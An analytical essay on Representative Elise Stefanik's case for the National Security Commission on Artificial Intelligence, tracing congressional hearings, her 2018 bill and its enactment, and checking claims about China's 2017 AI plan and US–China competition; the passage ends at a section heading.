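# Elise Stefanik's case for a national AI commission and her views on US–China competition

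## China's 2017 AI plan and Stefanik's warnings of January 2018

In March 2018, Elise Stefanik, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from northern New York, introduced the bill that led to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary independent body that Congress created to advise it and the president. She was chair of the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities at the time. The subcommittee oversaw the Pentagon's science and technology budget and DARPA, the defense research agency, and had spent several years reviewing China's progress in cyber operations, hypersonic weapons and directed energy. Her reasons for wanting a commission start with China, particularly the artificial intelligence (AI) plan its government published in the summer of 2017.

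### The 2017 plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan ("the 2017 plan") on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated the whole text into English within two weeks, in *Full Translation*. The plan acknowledges that China lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that its supply of top researchers falls far short of demand. It sets out three stages, each with a target for the size of China's AI industry and of related industries.

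In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations a month after the plan's release, Laskai converted the main targets at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The table uses his rate throughout.

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) |
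| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($750 billion) |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

Laskai put China's AI industry in 2017 at around 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion), so it would have to grow a hundredfold in thirteen years to meet the 2030 target. He found few concrete steps in the plan for getting there, which he considered normal for a document meant mainly to inform ministries and local officials of the leadership's priorities.

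One short section of the plan covers the military. In it, the State Council calls for "military-civilian integration," with regular channels between universities, companies, research institutes and the arms industry, and technology moving in both directions. It wants AI to support command decisions, defense equipment and what the translators call "military deduction" (probably war-gaming), and it wants civilian researchers to take on major defense projects. The plan also lists national defense among its general aims, but it devotes far more text to farms, hospitals, courts and factories.

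The plan sets a separate timetable for law and ethics. By 2020 China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas, by 2025 its first AI laws and a capacity for "security assessment and control", and by 2030 a fuller system of both. The State Council asks for research on who bears civil and criminal liability when AI is involved, for a way to trace decisions and hold people to account, and for a code of conduct for designers. It also wants supervision from the design of an algorithm to its use, with attention to risk and interpretability. Its stated goal of "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI overlaps with AI safety, the problem of making AI systems behave reliably and stay under human control. But the same passages also cover state secrets and jobs, and they contain no tests or thresholds.

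### "Dominance" by 2030

Stefanik raised the plan at a subcommittee hearing on 9 January 2018. In her opening statement, she gave "achieving dominance in artificial intelligence by 2030" as an example of China's published national plans. Her three witnesses came from Washington think tanks: Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security and William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The House Armed Services Committee published the transcript as *China’s Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019).

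That phrase is not in the translation by Creemers and colleagues, where the 2030 goal is for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center". Their translation does use the word "dominant", but to describe the market's role in allocating resources. Her own witnesses used milder terms. Scharre wrote of the "premier" global innovation center and Cheng of "a major center" for AI research and applications. The state-owned China Daily's *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà): Artificial intelligence plan* (2017) has the softest version, "one of the major" centers. Some of this variation arises because the Chinese adjective *zhuyao* can mean either "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to show which is meant.

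Stefanik's phrase overstated the plan's target. A country can be the leading center of a field while others remain strong in it, but dominance suggests that they do not, so "leadership by 2030" would have been a fair summary. The stronger reading had already appeared in the trade press in 2017, when Data Center Dynamics' *China announces major AI plans, hopes to become world leader by 2030* described China as aiming to "secure dominance by 2030". The plan's own language also gives her reading some support, such as its call to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology.

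### From industry target to government funding

Another member, Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, introduced a larger distortion. He told the witnesses he had read in their testimony that China was proposing "almost $150 billion in the next 5 years of funding" for AI, and compared this with US government investment of about $1 billion.

No such figure appears in the three written statements. It does match the plan's 2030 target for the size of the core AI industry, regardless of who funds it. In the plan's section on funding, the State Council gives no total and describes a mixture of public money, venture capital and companies' own spending, with the market in the leading role. Confusion between the industry target and a spending commitment began within a day of the plan's release. *China thinks it can build better AI than Google* (Pachal, 2017)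 opened by telling readers that China was willing to "bet $150 billion", then correctly described a $150 billion domestic industry by 2030 in the next sentence. It is unclear where Khanna got his version. Carter and Scharre both answered his question without correcting the number.

The error matters because of its size. Khanna's $150 billion over five years comes to $30 billion a year. Acharya and Arnold (2019) later estimated the real amount in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They took the Chinese finance ministry's totals for research spending in 2018, estimated AI's share from grant records and funding calls, and added a rough guess for the military. The result was a few billion dollars, about the same order of magnitude as planned US government spending for 2020. They had only low to moderate confidence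 in that estimate, but they were more confident in ruling out tens of billions a year, the range of Khanna's figure. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research center that works for the US government, used a stricter count and found just $138 million of AI-focused money in three Chinese civilian programs in 2018. It put investment through state-backed venture funds, a separate and less comparable category, at no more than $6 billion.

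A second comparison did come from the testimony. Carter had written that two Chinese cities alone had pledged $7 billion to AI projects, while the US government spent $1.1 billion on AI research and development in 2015. James Langevin of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, found the figures confusing and asked whether they measured the same thing. Carter conceded that the comparison was "not strictly apples to apples". It sets city pledges with no stated time period against one year of federal research spending, and it leaves out companies. Carter thought American companies were investing a great deal of money, and investing it better than their Chinese counterparts. He still maintained that Washington's direct funding of AI research was tiny and ought to grow, an argument that doesn't depend on the $7 billion figure.

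### Stefanik's argument at the hearing

Stefanik began by saying, without giving a figure, that China was raising its research and development spending "at an alarming pace" and rapidly closing its technology gaps. Langevin cited a prediction by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that China could pass the United States in total research spending by 2019.

Stefanik also argued that China was turning to domestic suppliers and putting up barriers to its market to end its dependence on foreign companies, investment and technology. She said this would bring China millions of well-paid jobs and would endanger US security if China cornered the market in technologies that the military needs. The witnesses had some evidence for the trend. Cheng pointed out that the world's fastest supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight, ran entirely on Chinese-made processors. Carter described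 a state fund that had put more than $20 billion into China's chip industry, whose revenue rose by almost 20 percent in 2017, compared with 3.4 percent in the rest of the world. But Stefanik's claim was too sweeping as a description of AI policy, because the State Council's 2017 plan invites foreign companies to open AI research centers in China and urges Chinese firms to work with leading institutes abroad.

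Stefanik then turned to data, which she called an "enabling" commodity, and warned that on current trends China would have roughly 30 percent of the world's data by 2030. Carter's written statement contains the same forecast, along with a figure of 20 percent by 2020. When Stefanik returned to the subject in the second round of questions, Scharre explained that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, needs large volumes of examples, and that China's hundreds of millions of internet users, many of whom bank by phone, are a source of such data. Stefanik was also concerned about genetic data, and cited Chinese laws against exporting health and genomic data and hacks of American health care systems that had been traced to China.

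Carter accepted the forecast that 30 percent of the data would be in China, but told the subcommittee that "we have a huge advantage on the other 70". China had 1.4 billion people, but Facebook had more than 2 billion users, and the largest social media, messaging and email services were American. He added in writing that the American services' users were more varied, whereas Chinese companies held data almost entirely on Chinese consumers. He warned that other governments' privacy and data-storage rules, including the European Union's, could erode this advantage. A country's share of the world's data is also a crude measure of its strength in AI. Much of the data that people and devices generate is unlabeled and unsorted, as Scharre noted, and its value depends on who can access it and make sense of it.

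Stefanik observed that China's leaders seemed to understand that advanced technology drives economic growth. She thought Congress might need to relearn this amid its fights over sequestration (automatic budget cuts) and continuing resolutions (stopgap funding bills). She argued that the United States should define a national science and technology strategy, since Chinese dominance was "not a foregone conclusion". She wanted the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, a newly re-established Pentagon post, to lead the effort.

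The statement is unclear about who was ahead. Near the start, it describes China as closing its gaps with the United States, but near the end it says the United States must "close the gap with China". On AI, the witnesses broadly supported the first description. Scharre ranked China second to the United States, and Carter called the competition "neck and neck". Quantum technology was the only field in which Carter thought China might already lead.

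### How can a different kind of government compete?

Cheng had described China's effort as a "whole-of-society approach" involving government, companies, universities and the military. In her first question to the panel, Stefanik asked how the United States, with a fundamentally different government and society, could compete with that, what its limitations were, and what Congress would have to do to have a "moonshot goal" in technology.

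Cheng argued that President Eisenhower could have copied the Soviet Union's state-run arms industry in the 1950s but chose to rely on private firms and tax incentives, an approach that won in the end. Cheng recommended doing the same again, with broad incentives that let the profit motive push companies to pursue many technologies at once.

Scharre agreed that the American system was better and talked mostly about people. He said the United States had to educate researchers, attract others from abroad and keep them. In his opening statement, he had cited news reports that Chinese firms saw the Trump administration's immigration policies as a chance to lure talent away. He also wanted the Defense Department to remove the rules that kept technology companies from working with it. He thought China's model of military-civil fusion made it easier there to put private advances to military use.

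Carter was less comfortable with the appeal to freedom. He said Americans tend to treat freedom as both necessary and sufficient for innovation, but the Soviet space program showed that an unfree country can innovate. Companies also need skilled people and a market to sell into. He gave the example of self-driving cars, where unsettled questions of liability and regulation were holding back investment in technology that might later have military uses.

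Nobody on the panel wanted to imitate Chinese planning, which Carter criticized in his written statement for "enormous bureaucratic inefficiencies". None of them proposed a moonshot either, but they disagreed about how much the US government should do instead. Scharre favored wider screening of foreign investment, guided by a list of critical technologies. Cheng objected that officials always have a reason to add items to such lists but never to remove them. Carter supported some reform of the screening but did not want to keep out Chinese students and capital, and he wanted more public money for basic research. Only Cheng doubted Khanna's suggestion of an AI center inside the Defense Department.

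In his opening statement, Langevin asked for a strategy that builds American technological strength "as opposed to a strategy that simply attempts to counter one country's activities", and he warned against closing ranks and alienating scientists elsewhere. He repeated the point in the second round. A strategy aimed at China leans toward restricting what China can buy and learn, while one aimed at American capacity leans toward education, research funding and openness to foreign talent. The two can conflict, as they do over Chinese graduate students. Carter's written statement ended with a similar argument, that the goal had to be wider than beating China because Russia, Iran and North Korea saw the same American weaknesses.

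### The article of 28 January

The Washington Times (2018) published an article by Stefanik nineteen days after the hearing. Much of it repeats her opening statement word for word, including the line about dominance by 2030. She also repeated the forecast about 30 percent of the world's data but left out the reply from Carter, one of her witnesses, who thought American companies had a head start on the rest. She added that data was "the new currency" and that China was "about to strike it rich".

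She opened with a December 2017 conference in Wuzhen, in eastern China, which the heads of Apple and Google had attended and whose theme was an open digital economy. It troubled Stefanik that the United States, where the internet began, was not hosting such an event. She then drew a contrast she had not drawn at the hearing, writing that China's vision for technology and the internet rested "more on control than on the democratic values" of the United States, among which she counted free markets and capitalism.

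The 2017 plan contains plenty of evidence for her claim about control, though she offered none. The State Council wants AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to maintain social stability, and it calls for video analysis, biometric identification and "intelligent security and police products". Her claim about markets is weaker. The plan lists "Market-Dominant" among its four basic principles and leaves companies to choose the technical path and set product standards, under state guidance. Stefanik was herself asking Washington for more direction than it had been giving.

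At the hearing, Stefanik warned that China might "leap ahead" in the technologies under discussion, which left unclear who was ahead at the time. In the article, she wrote that it might do so in sectors "the United States currently dominates", which made clear that the United States was ahead.

Near the middle, Stefanik added that "in the end, this is not about China" but about what the United States could and must do to keep its own technological edge. Langevin had urged something similar. Although she had just spent most of a page on China, the proposals that follow are nearly all domestic, such as modernizing defense laboratories, supporting small businesses and forming partnerships with private companies. She wanted the Pentagon to adopt the new technologies itself while watching for their use by adversaries. She also called for "national-level strategies" for particular fields, listing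 machine learning and AI first, then genomics and advanced computing. At the hearing she had spoken only of one strategy for science and technology as a whole.

Stefanik promised to turn what the subcommittee had learned into action "in the coming weeks". On 20 March, seven weeks later, she introduced H.R. 5356, the bill to establish the commission.

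## The 2018 bill and the reasons she gave for a commission

Stefanik explained H.R. 5356 ("the 2018 bill") in a short press statement on 21 March 2018, the day after she introduced it. The Hill's *GOP rep introduces bill to address national security risks of artificial intelligence* quoted four sentences of the statement, and the other outlets that covered the bill used the same four.

### The statement of 21 March

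She opened by predicting that AI "will likely touch every aspect of our lives". The prediction is hard to test because she gave no date or measure. It is a reason for a very wide inquiry, covering schools, hospitals and offices as well as the armed forces, and it doesn't explain why a commission should put national security first.

She then listed things AI had already produced: web search, software that recognizes objects in photos and videos, prediction models, self-driving cars and robots. The list supports the modest claim that AI was already a working technology. Web search is a good example, but self-driving cars are a weaker one, given the obstacles to investment that Carter had described in January. None of her examples is specifically military, although she knew of one. At the January hearing, she had praised the momentum of several new Pentagon efforts, including a working group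 on "algorithmic warfare", according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript. Scharre told her that this group was already trying to bring commercial AI into the department.

Her main claim was that it was "critical to our national security" and to the wider economy that the United States "becomes the global leader" in developing AI further. "Becomes" suggests that it was not yet the leader, but her January article had said that the United States currently dominated the sectors in question, and her bill covers how the country can "maintain a technological advantage". She may have meant leadership in the next stage of AI, which would resolve the conflict, but the wording is ambiguous. She also didn't say why the country had to be first. An economy can gain a great deal from technology invented elsewhere, so the economic claim needs more argument than she gave it. The security claim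 is easier to defend because, as she had warned in January, a rival that is ahead may refuse to sell what the military needs.

The last of the four sentences gave the commission's job as reviewing advances in AI, "identify[ing] our nation's AI needs" and recommending a direction. This assumes that nobody in government was already doing that well enough, and the January hearing provided some evidence that nobody was. Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, pointed out that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had gone a year without a director. Carter replied that the Obama administration had set officials to work on difficult AI policy questions, and that they would now "have no one to report to when they find answers". Scharre also worried about the lack of leadership. Cheng did not, and said he preferred an empty seat to a director who promoted high-technology cooperation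 with China.

### Where China comes in

None of the four sentences mentions China, but reporters brought it up in their coverage of the bill. The Hill noted that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump* (2018) discussed the bill in the context of China's challenge to American alliances in Asia. *Stefanik aims to establish military-focused AI commission* (Doubleday, 2018) ended with Beijing's goal of "dominating the industry by 2030", close to the phrase Stefanik had used in January. Readers of these stories could easily have thought that China was her stated reason.

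The bill does not name China and refers only to "foreign country advances" and "foreign investments". This is weak evidence about Stefanik's motives, because laws often avoid naming rivals. Two senators, Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, introduced a similar bill on 9 May that also leaves China out. But in their press release, the Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto's *Cortez Masto, Ernst Introduce Bill to Prepare U.S. for Advances* (2018), Cortez Masto hoped to "stay ahead of countries like China", and Ernst named both Russia and China as competitors.

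Stefanik was probably still thinking about China seven weeks after her article. Most likely, China explains why she acted when she did, while her public case for the commission rested on the importance of AI and on American leadership. Her January overstatement of the 2017 plan therefore does not undermine that case, since the United States would have reason to work out its own needs either way. Without China, though, little in the four sentences explains the urgency.

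### What the bill would have the commission do

The bill has only two sections, one of which is its title. The tracking site Bill Sponsor reproduces it in full as the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). The commission's general task was to consider "the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" by the United States to meet the country's national security needs, "including economic risk", and any other needs of the Defense Department. That task did not include considering whether the country should advance AI.

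Ten topics follow:

- American competitiveness, including economic security and partnerships with companies
- ways to keep a technological advantage, including in quantum and high-performance computing
- trends in international cooperation and competition, including foreign investment
- ways to encourage basic and advanced research
- education and incentives to attract talent
- the risks of military AI, at home and abroad
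- ethics
- data standards and the sharing of open training data
- privacy and security measures for data
- anything else the commission thought relevant to the common defense

The bill's list includes talent, basic research, data and foreign investment, all of which had come up at the January hearing. The bill does not take a side in the witnesses' dispute over screening foreign investment. Its definition of AI is also broad, covering any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve when given data. That includes most of the consumer products in her statement.

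The commission would cover a broad list of topics, but only people responsible for defense would choose its 11 members. The secretary of defense would appoint three, and the chairman and senior minority member of each chamber's Armed Services Committee would appoint two each. Republicans chaired both committees in 2018, so they and President Trump's defense secretary would have filled seven seats and Democrats four. The bill did not require any member to know about AI, economics or law. If an appointer missed the 90-day deadline, the commission would lose that seat. The members would elect their own chair.

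Under the bill, the commission could spend up to $10 million of the Defense Department's money for fiscal year 2019. It had to send the president and Congress a first report within 180 days of the bill becoming law and a comprehensive one within a year, then another each year until it was due to close on 1 October 2020. Since the officials appointing members had 90 days to choose them, the commission might have had only three months to hire staff and write its first report. It would have had about two years in total. Doubleday described it as "yearlong" and as ending at the start of fiscal year 2020, but 1 October 2020 is the start of fiscal year 2021.

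### Why a commission?

Others had proposed different bodies. On 15 March, five days before Stefanik introduced her bill, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense by then at the Center for a New American Security, called for a national push on AI that should include considering a "national AI agency". Federal Times reported that he wanted such an agency to deal with intellectual property and to combine the strengths of the Pentagon's laboratories and the technology industry, to benefit medicine, finance and transportation as well as defense. He said nothing would happen without help from Congress, either from a caucus or from a member willing to lead.

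At the January hearing, Khanna had proposed a smaller step, an AI center inside the Defense Department. Cheng thought it would be "yet another bureaucracy" and would probably have to follow the purchasing rules that all three witnesses had identified as an obstacle. He preferred prizes for private inventors, lighter regulation and looser antitrust rules, so that small companies could work together without fear of lawsuits. Scharre supported a center if its main purpose was to draw on private companies' existing work. Carter noted that the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had recommended such a center. He took it as a good sign that industry leaders were asking for a center, and wanted their advice on its design.

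Congress already had a third option before it, the FUTURE of AI Act, which a group of senators and representatives from both parties had introduced in December 2017. According to *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2017), the act would set up a federal advisory committee on the economic opportunities and effects of AI.

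Stefanik did not compare these options in the sentences the press quoted, but her bill contains a likely reason for her choice. The commission's first report was to include recommendations "to more effectively organize the Federal Government". The commission could therefore study whether the country needed an AI agency, and creating one first would have settled that question. In January she had said that the government needed organizing to keep up with technology, but she did not say how.

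A commission also avoided most of Cheng's objection, since it would buy no technology and would close on a fixed date. It was inexpensive and gave both parties seats. Its drawback was delay. Scharre and Carter wanted a center because it could start bringing commercial AI into the Pentagon, whereas a commission could only write reports that the president and Congress could ignore. The advisory committee in the FUTURE of AI Act had the same weakness. Stefanik's commission had a practical advantage over that committee because its focus on national security meant it could go into the defense authorization act, which Congress passes every year.

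The government ended up with both a commission and an AI effort within the Defense Department. CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018) notes that section 238 of the defense act also required the secretary of defense to write a strategic plan for AI and coordinate the department's work on it. Inside Defense reported that by December 2018 the department also had a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and that the department's chief information officer expected the center to help carry out the commission's recommendations.

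Members of Congress have since reused the model. A later defense act created a 12-member National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, but placed it in the legislative branch. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed a commission on quantum computing in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which repeats the opening of Stefanik's bill almost word for word.

### From the bill to section 1051

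Stefanik said from the start that she hoped to fold her bill into the defense authorization act, and the drafting fits that plan. The bill has no subtitles, but its text uses the phrase "this subtitle", as part of a larger law would. It did not advance as a separate bill. ProPublica's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) lists eight cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats, and referrals to several committees, with no action after 22 May.

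The Senate bill didn't get out of committee either, according to LegiScan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). It has the same budget, deadlines and end date as Stefanik's bill, and much of the same wording. The changes mostly broaden it. In the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), Ernst and Cortez Masto listed 14 topics, adding workers who lose their jobs to AI, theft of intellectual property and the use of AI by the police. They wanted an economist as chair or vice chair, and public reports in which members could dissent. They also raised the number of members to 15, with five seats going to the commerce secretary and the leaders of the two committees that handle commerce, and four to the intelligence committees.

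The House debated the defense act in late May. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2018) for 23 May lists only one amendment under Stefanik's name, which would make foreign-owned media outlets report on their funding and foreign ties. Two Democrats offered amendments on AI that day. Grace Meng of New York added oversight to the duties of a planned Pentagon council on AI, and Sheila Jackson Lee of Texas wanted a report on AI to cover "Opportunities and Risks". No floor remarks by Stefanik about the commission in 2018 have been found, so the March statement is the best evidence of her reasons that year.

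President Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018 at Fort Drum, an army base in Stefanik's district. Section 1051 of the act established the commission, and the American Institute of Physics called Stefanik "the key lawmaker" behind it. The table compares section 1051 with the two bills.

| | Stefanik's bill | Senate bill | Section 1051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Appointed by the executive branch | 3 (Defense) | 3 (2 Defense, 1 Commerce) | 3 (2 Defense, 1 Commerce) |
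| Appointed by members of Congress | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Needs to be met | "national security", "including economic risk" | "national and economic security" | "national security and defense" |
| First report | 180 days | 180 days | 6 months |
| Comprehensive report | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

The deadlines barely changed between Stefanik's bill and the defense authorization act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018), a law firm's summary of the act, lists a six-month deadline for the first report. Inside Defense reported that the comprehensive report was due in August 2019, a year after the signing. The officials responsible for appointing members had until 13 November 2018, about three months, as in Stefanik's bill.

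The law follows the Senate bill on membership. Defense leaders no longer made all the appointments, and people responsible for trade, industry and intelligence were brought in. The commission's purpose, however, became narrower. As HSToday quotes it, the enacted charge is to address "the national security and defense needs of the United States", with no mention of the economic risk that both bills had included. Stefanik had given two reasons for wanting American leadership in AI, security and the "broader economy", but the commission's general charge includes only security.

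## Is the United States falling behind? Her questions and statements since December 2018

On 11 December 2018, near the end of her time as chair, Stefanik asked the subcommittee's two Pentagon witnesses whether the country was already losing to China. They were Lisa Porter, deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, whose office had just opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The exchange appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019).

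### "How do we measure that?"

Stefanik said she was deeply concerned to read "headline after headline announcing the U.S.'s looming defeat" in the race for AI dominance. She then read from a *Foreign Policy* article that put private investment in AI in North America in 2016 at $15 billion to $23 billion, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programs that year. According to the article, China said it held more than 20 percent of AI patents and planned to build an AI sector worth $150 billion by 2030. She asked whether the United States was already falling behind and, if so, how far.

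Those figures don't show that the United States was falling behind. The first is a sign of American strength, unless only government money counts. The patent share was China's own claim, and patents vary widely in value. The $150 billion is the 2017 plan's target for the industry, which the article described correctly and Khanna did not. Stefanik also read aloud the passage's prediction of "many AI arms races" rather than a single military one, then asked about one overall lead. If that prediction is right, a country could lead in some races and trail in others.

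"We are not behind," Porter answered. She said the United States was ahead but in danger of losing its position. Stefanik cut in to ask how it was ahead. "How do we measure that?" she asked.

Porter began with talent, saying that even the Chinese thought American universities had quite a lead, together with those of Britain and Canada. She credited this to decades of funding from DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which had continued through the "AI winters", when interest in the field collapsed. She also cited a private sector that quickly turns research into products. She thought China had figured out this approach, which was why it was putting so much more money into universities and start-ups.

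Stefanik's follow-up was a good one, but Porter only half answered it. The talent, steady funding and lively companies Porter cited are reasons to expect a lead, but she gave no figure for its size. She was also partly praising her own side, since her office oversaw DARPA. Still, her answer fits Scharre's January ranking of China as second, and it is a little more confident than Carter's "neck and neck".

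CNAS's *Congress Can Help the United States Lead in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published the day before the hearing, made the narrower complaint that the United States was behind many other nations in writing a national plan for AI. More than a dozen countries besides China had already written one. The commission could help with the missing plan. CNAS considered the United States and China tied on companies, with five of the top ten AI start-ups American and five Chinese.

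The hearing produced one rough measure of a shortfall. Deasy's new center had nearly 30 people, and in a written answer afterwards he estimated that the department needed several thousand with AI skills. That shortfall was relative to the Pentagon's own needs, not to China. The Pentagon's AI projects were also hard to count. When Stefanik asked about the "hundreds" that a senior official had mentioned, Deasy replied that some were closer to business analytics than to machine learning.

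Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked whether the $2 billion DARPA had announced for AI over five years would keep the country ahead. Porter thought $400 million a year was reasonable and said it also mattered that DARPA spends its money on risky ideas that others won't try.

### The race for data

Stefanik had warned in January about China's growing share of the world's data. In December she called data "the fuel for AI" and said that part of an AI arms race was "a race for data". Porter mentioned a New York Times report on Chinese workplaces where people label data to train algorithms. But Porter didn't think the United States should try to win by having more data, and wanted algorithms that need less of it.

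Porter told Langevin that DARPA had already made 16 awards of about $1 million each, within 90 days of announcing the topic, for work on building physics into machine learning so that it needs fewer examples. She had also pointed out in her opening statement that systems trained on internet images generally do worse on drone or satellite pictures. That weakens the January argument about China's hundreds of millions of internet users, at least for military purposes, because phone payment records don't help train a system to recognize tanks.

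By September 2020, Democrats controlled the House, Langevin chaired the subcommittee, and Stefanik was its senior Republican. Four members of the commission testified on September 17, including its chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and its vice chair, Robert Work. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), Stefanik's one question is again about data, this time about sharing it. She said that the government classifies or controls many of the data sets that could train military AI, and that companies worry about their intellectual property when they share theirs. She asked how the two sides could get past that.

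Schmidt suggested a broad exemption for research, with privacy safeguards. He also said that some problems in AI "seem to only get better with more data", which is hard to reconcile with Porter's hopes. Over the next few years, language models improved as developers trained them on far more text, which supported his view.

Work answered with a story from his time as deputy secretary of defense. Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have computers sort through drone video, had stalled because the video it needed for training was classified. Work asked what would happen if the department declassified it. He said doing so turned out to be easy and gave away no secrets. He wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the department's chief data officer to have the power to make such decisions themselves.

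This question was more useful than the one about China's share of the world's data, because Congress can change who is allowed to declassify drone footage but can do little about how many people in China bank by phone.

### The plenary speech and the 11 amendments

In her opening statement at the same hearing, Stefanik recalled speaking at the commission's first plenary session, about a year after she introduced the 2018 bill. She had told the commissioners that AI needed to be "transformative". She had said that "we are failing to embrace this new technology to its fullest" unless AI changed how the military operates, how the country views its collective defense, who it employs and where it puts its money.

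That is a demanding standard, but meeting it doesn't require being ahead of China, and a country could lead the world in AI research and still fall far short of it. She didn't mention China that day in either her statement or her question.

She praised two recent demonstrations. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight, an algorithm from a small Maryland company beat an experienced Air Force pilot in a simulated air battle. In the other, a hypervelocity weapon shot down a cruise missile with help from an AI battle management system. She quoted the defense secretary, Mark Esper, on the "tectonic impact" of machine learning on warfare, and the head of Northern Command, who said he was "not a skeptic after watching today". Both demonstrations showed what the technology could do, but neither met the standard in her speech. The dogfighting algorithm can change how the Air Force operates only when the service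 has aircraft, training and tactics built around it.

Stefanik also reported that she and Langevin had sponsored 11 amendments to that year's defense authorization act, all of which came from the commission's first-quarter recommendations. Most concerned the AI workforce. Another commissioner, José-Marie Griffiths, listed several workforce measures in the year's bill that she wanted Congress to keep:

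- AI training for human resources staff
- part-time jobs in government laboratories for university faculty
- questions on computational thinking in the armed forces' aptitude test

These are modest steps for anyone who wants to change how a military fights. Griffiths herself told the subcommittee that "incremental changes are not going to make a difference" to the workforce. But Langevin said in March 2021, two years after the commission's first meeting, that the package had produced 13 provisions in the final act.

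### Schmidt's "year or two"

In September 2020, it was Schmidt who talked about China, telling the subcommittee that it was "no longer a near peer" in AI but a peer. He said the commission had spent a lot of time discussing how close China was, and that in his own view "within a year or two is close enough to be a serious issue".

On its own this sounds much worse than Porter's answer, but Schmidt also said that the Chinese were not the leaders in most cases, with TikTok's recommendation algorithm as a possible exception. When Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, joked that the United States should announce it would lead the world in AI by 2029, a year before China's target, Schmidt replied, "I think we already are the global leader". Together, his remarks describe an American lead of a year or two. Unlike Porter, he estimated the length of the lead, but he didn't explain how he arrived at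 it. He was also a technical adviser to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and was asking Congress for more federal spending on AI research. That gives readers a reason to want an explanation, but not to dismiss his estimate.

Larsen then raised Kai-Fu Lee's argument, from his 2018 book on AI, that Americans are better at inventing AI and the Chinese are better at applying it. Schmidt, a friend of Lee's, said nobody really knew whether this was right, but he worried that if "we invent it and they apply it", American companies could lose the global market that had made them so large.

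Langevin asked what would happen if the United States kept Chinese students out. Schmidt said he had been surprised by how many of the best American papers had Chinese graduate students as authors, and that US research would suffer without them. He supported the Pathway Act, a proposal in Congress to help foreign experts in fields important to defense stay in the country. Langevin said it would start with just ten people.

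### March 2021: a deadline

The commission published its 751-page final report in March 2021, and four commissioners presented it at a joint hearing on March 12. The transcript is the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Schmidt asked for annual federal spending on AI research to rise to as much as $40 billion within about five years, and for a White House technology council under the vice president. He also wanted the country to stay two generations ahead of China in making chips. The commission's main deadline was for the nation to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Work explained that for the armed forces this meant having the foundations in place to use AI widely.

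Stefanik called the report "stark". She told the hearing it had concluded that China "will achieve superiority over the U.S. within the next decade" unless the country solved its problems of organization and investment by 2025. This is firmer than the passage that Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the other subcommittee, read from the report a few minutes later. That passage says China has the "might, the talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within ten years, but not that it is on course to do so. Her version was still conditional, unlike "dominance by 2030" in 2018.

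By 2021 she had also come to treat the United States as plainly ahead, with four years to secure its position. In 2018 she had focused on what China was doing, but now she talked mostly about what the US government was failing to do. She named slow purchasing rules, weak ties to private companies and, above all, a shortage of skilled people.

Stefanik also called for a "whole-of-government approach" to national strategy. Three years earlier, she had wanted a single Pentagon official to lead the effort. The new approach would involve far more of the government than the Pentagon, but unlike China's whole-of-society approach, it would not put companies and universities under the state's direction.

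Most of her questions were about a proposed Digital Service Academy, a tuition-free university whose graduates would owe the government five years of work. She asked what stood in its way. Mignon Clyburn, another commissioner, said skeptics wondered about the cost and whether the country needed another service academy. Clyburn also said it would take up to seven years to graduate a first class. Seven years would end in 2028 at the earliest, well past the 2025 deadline, so Stefanik asked what the government could do in the meantime.

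Clyburn suggested a reserve of technologists who would work for the government 38 days a year, new career tracks so that AI specialists could be promoted without leaving their field, and more scholarships. Work added that the military already employed many good coders and needed to identify them. This was Stefanik's best exchange at the hearing, because it exposed a gap between the commission's favorite proposal and its timetable.

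She also said that she and Langevin had introduced a bill the year before to keep technical talent in the United States, probably the Pathway Act that Schmidt had praised.

### From AI strategy to Chinese products

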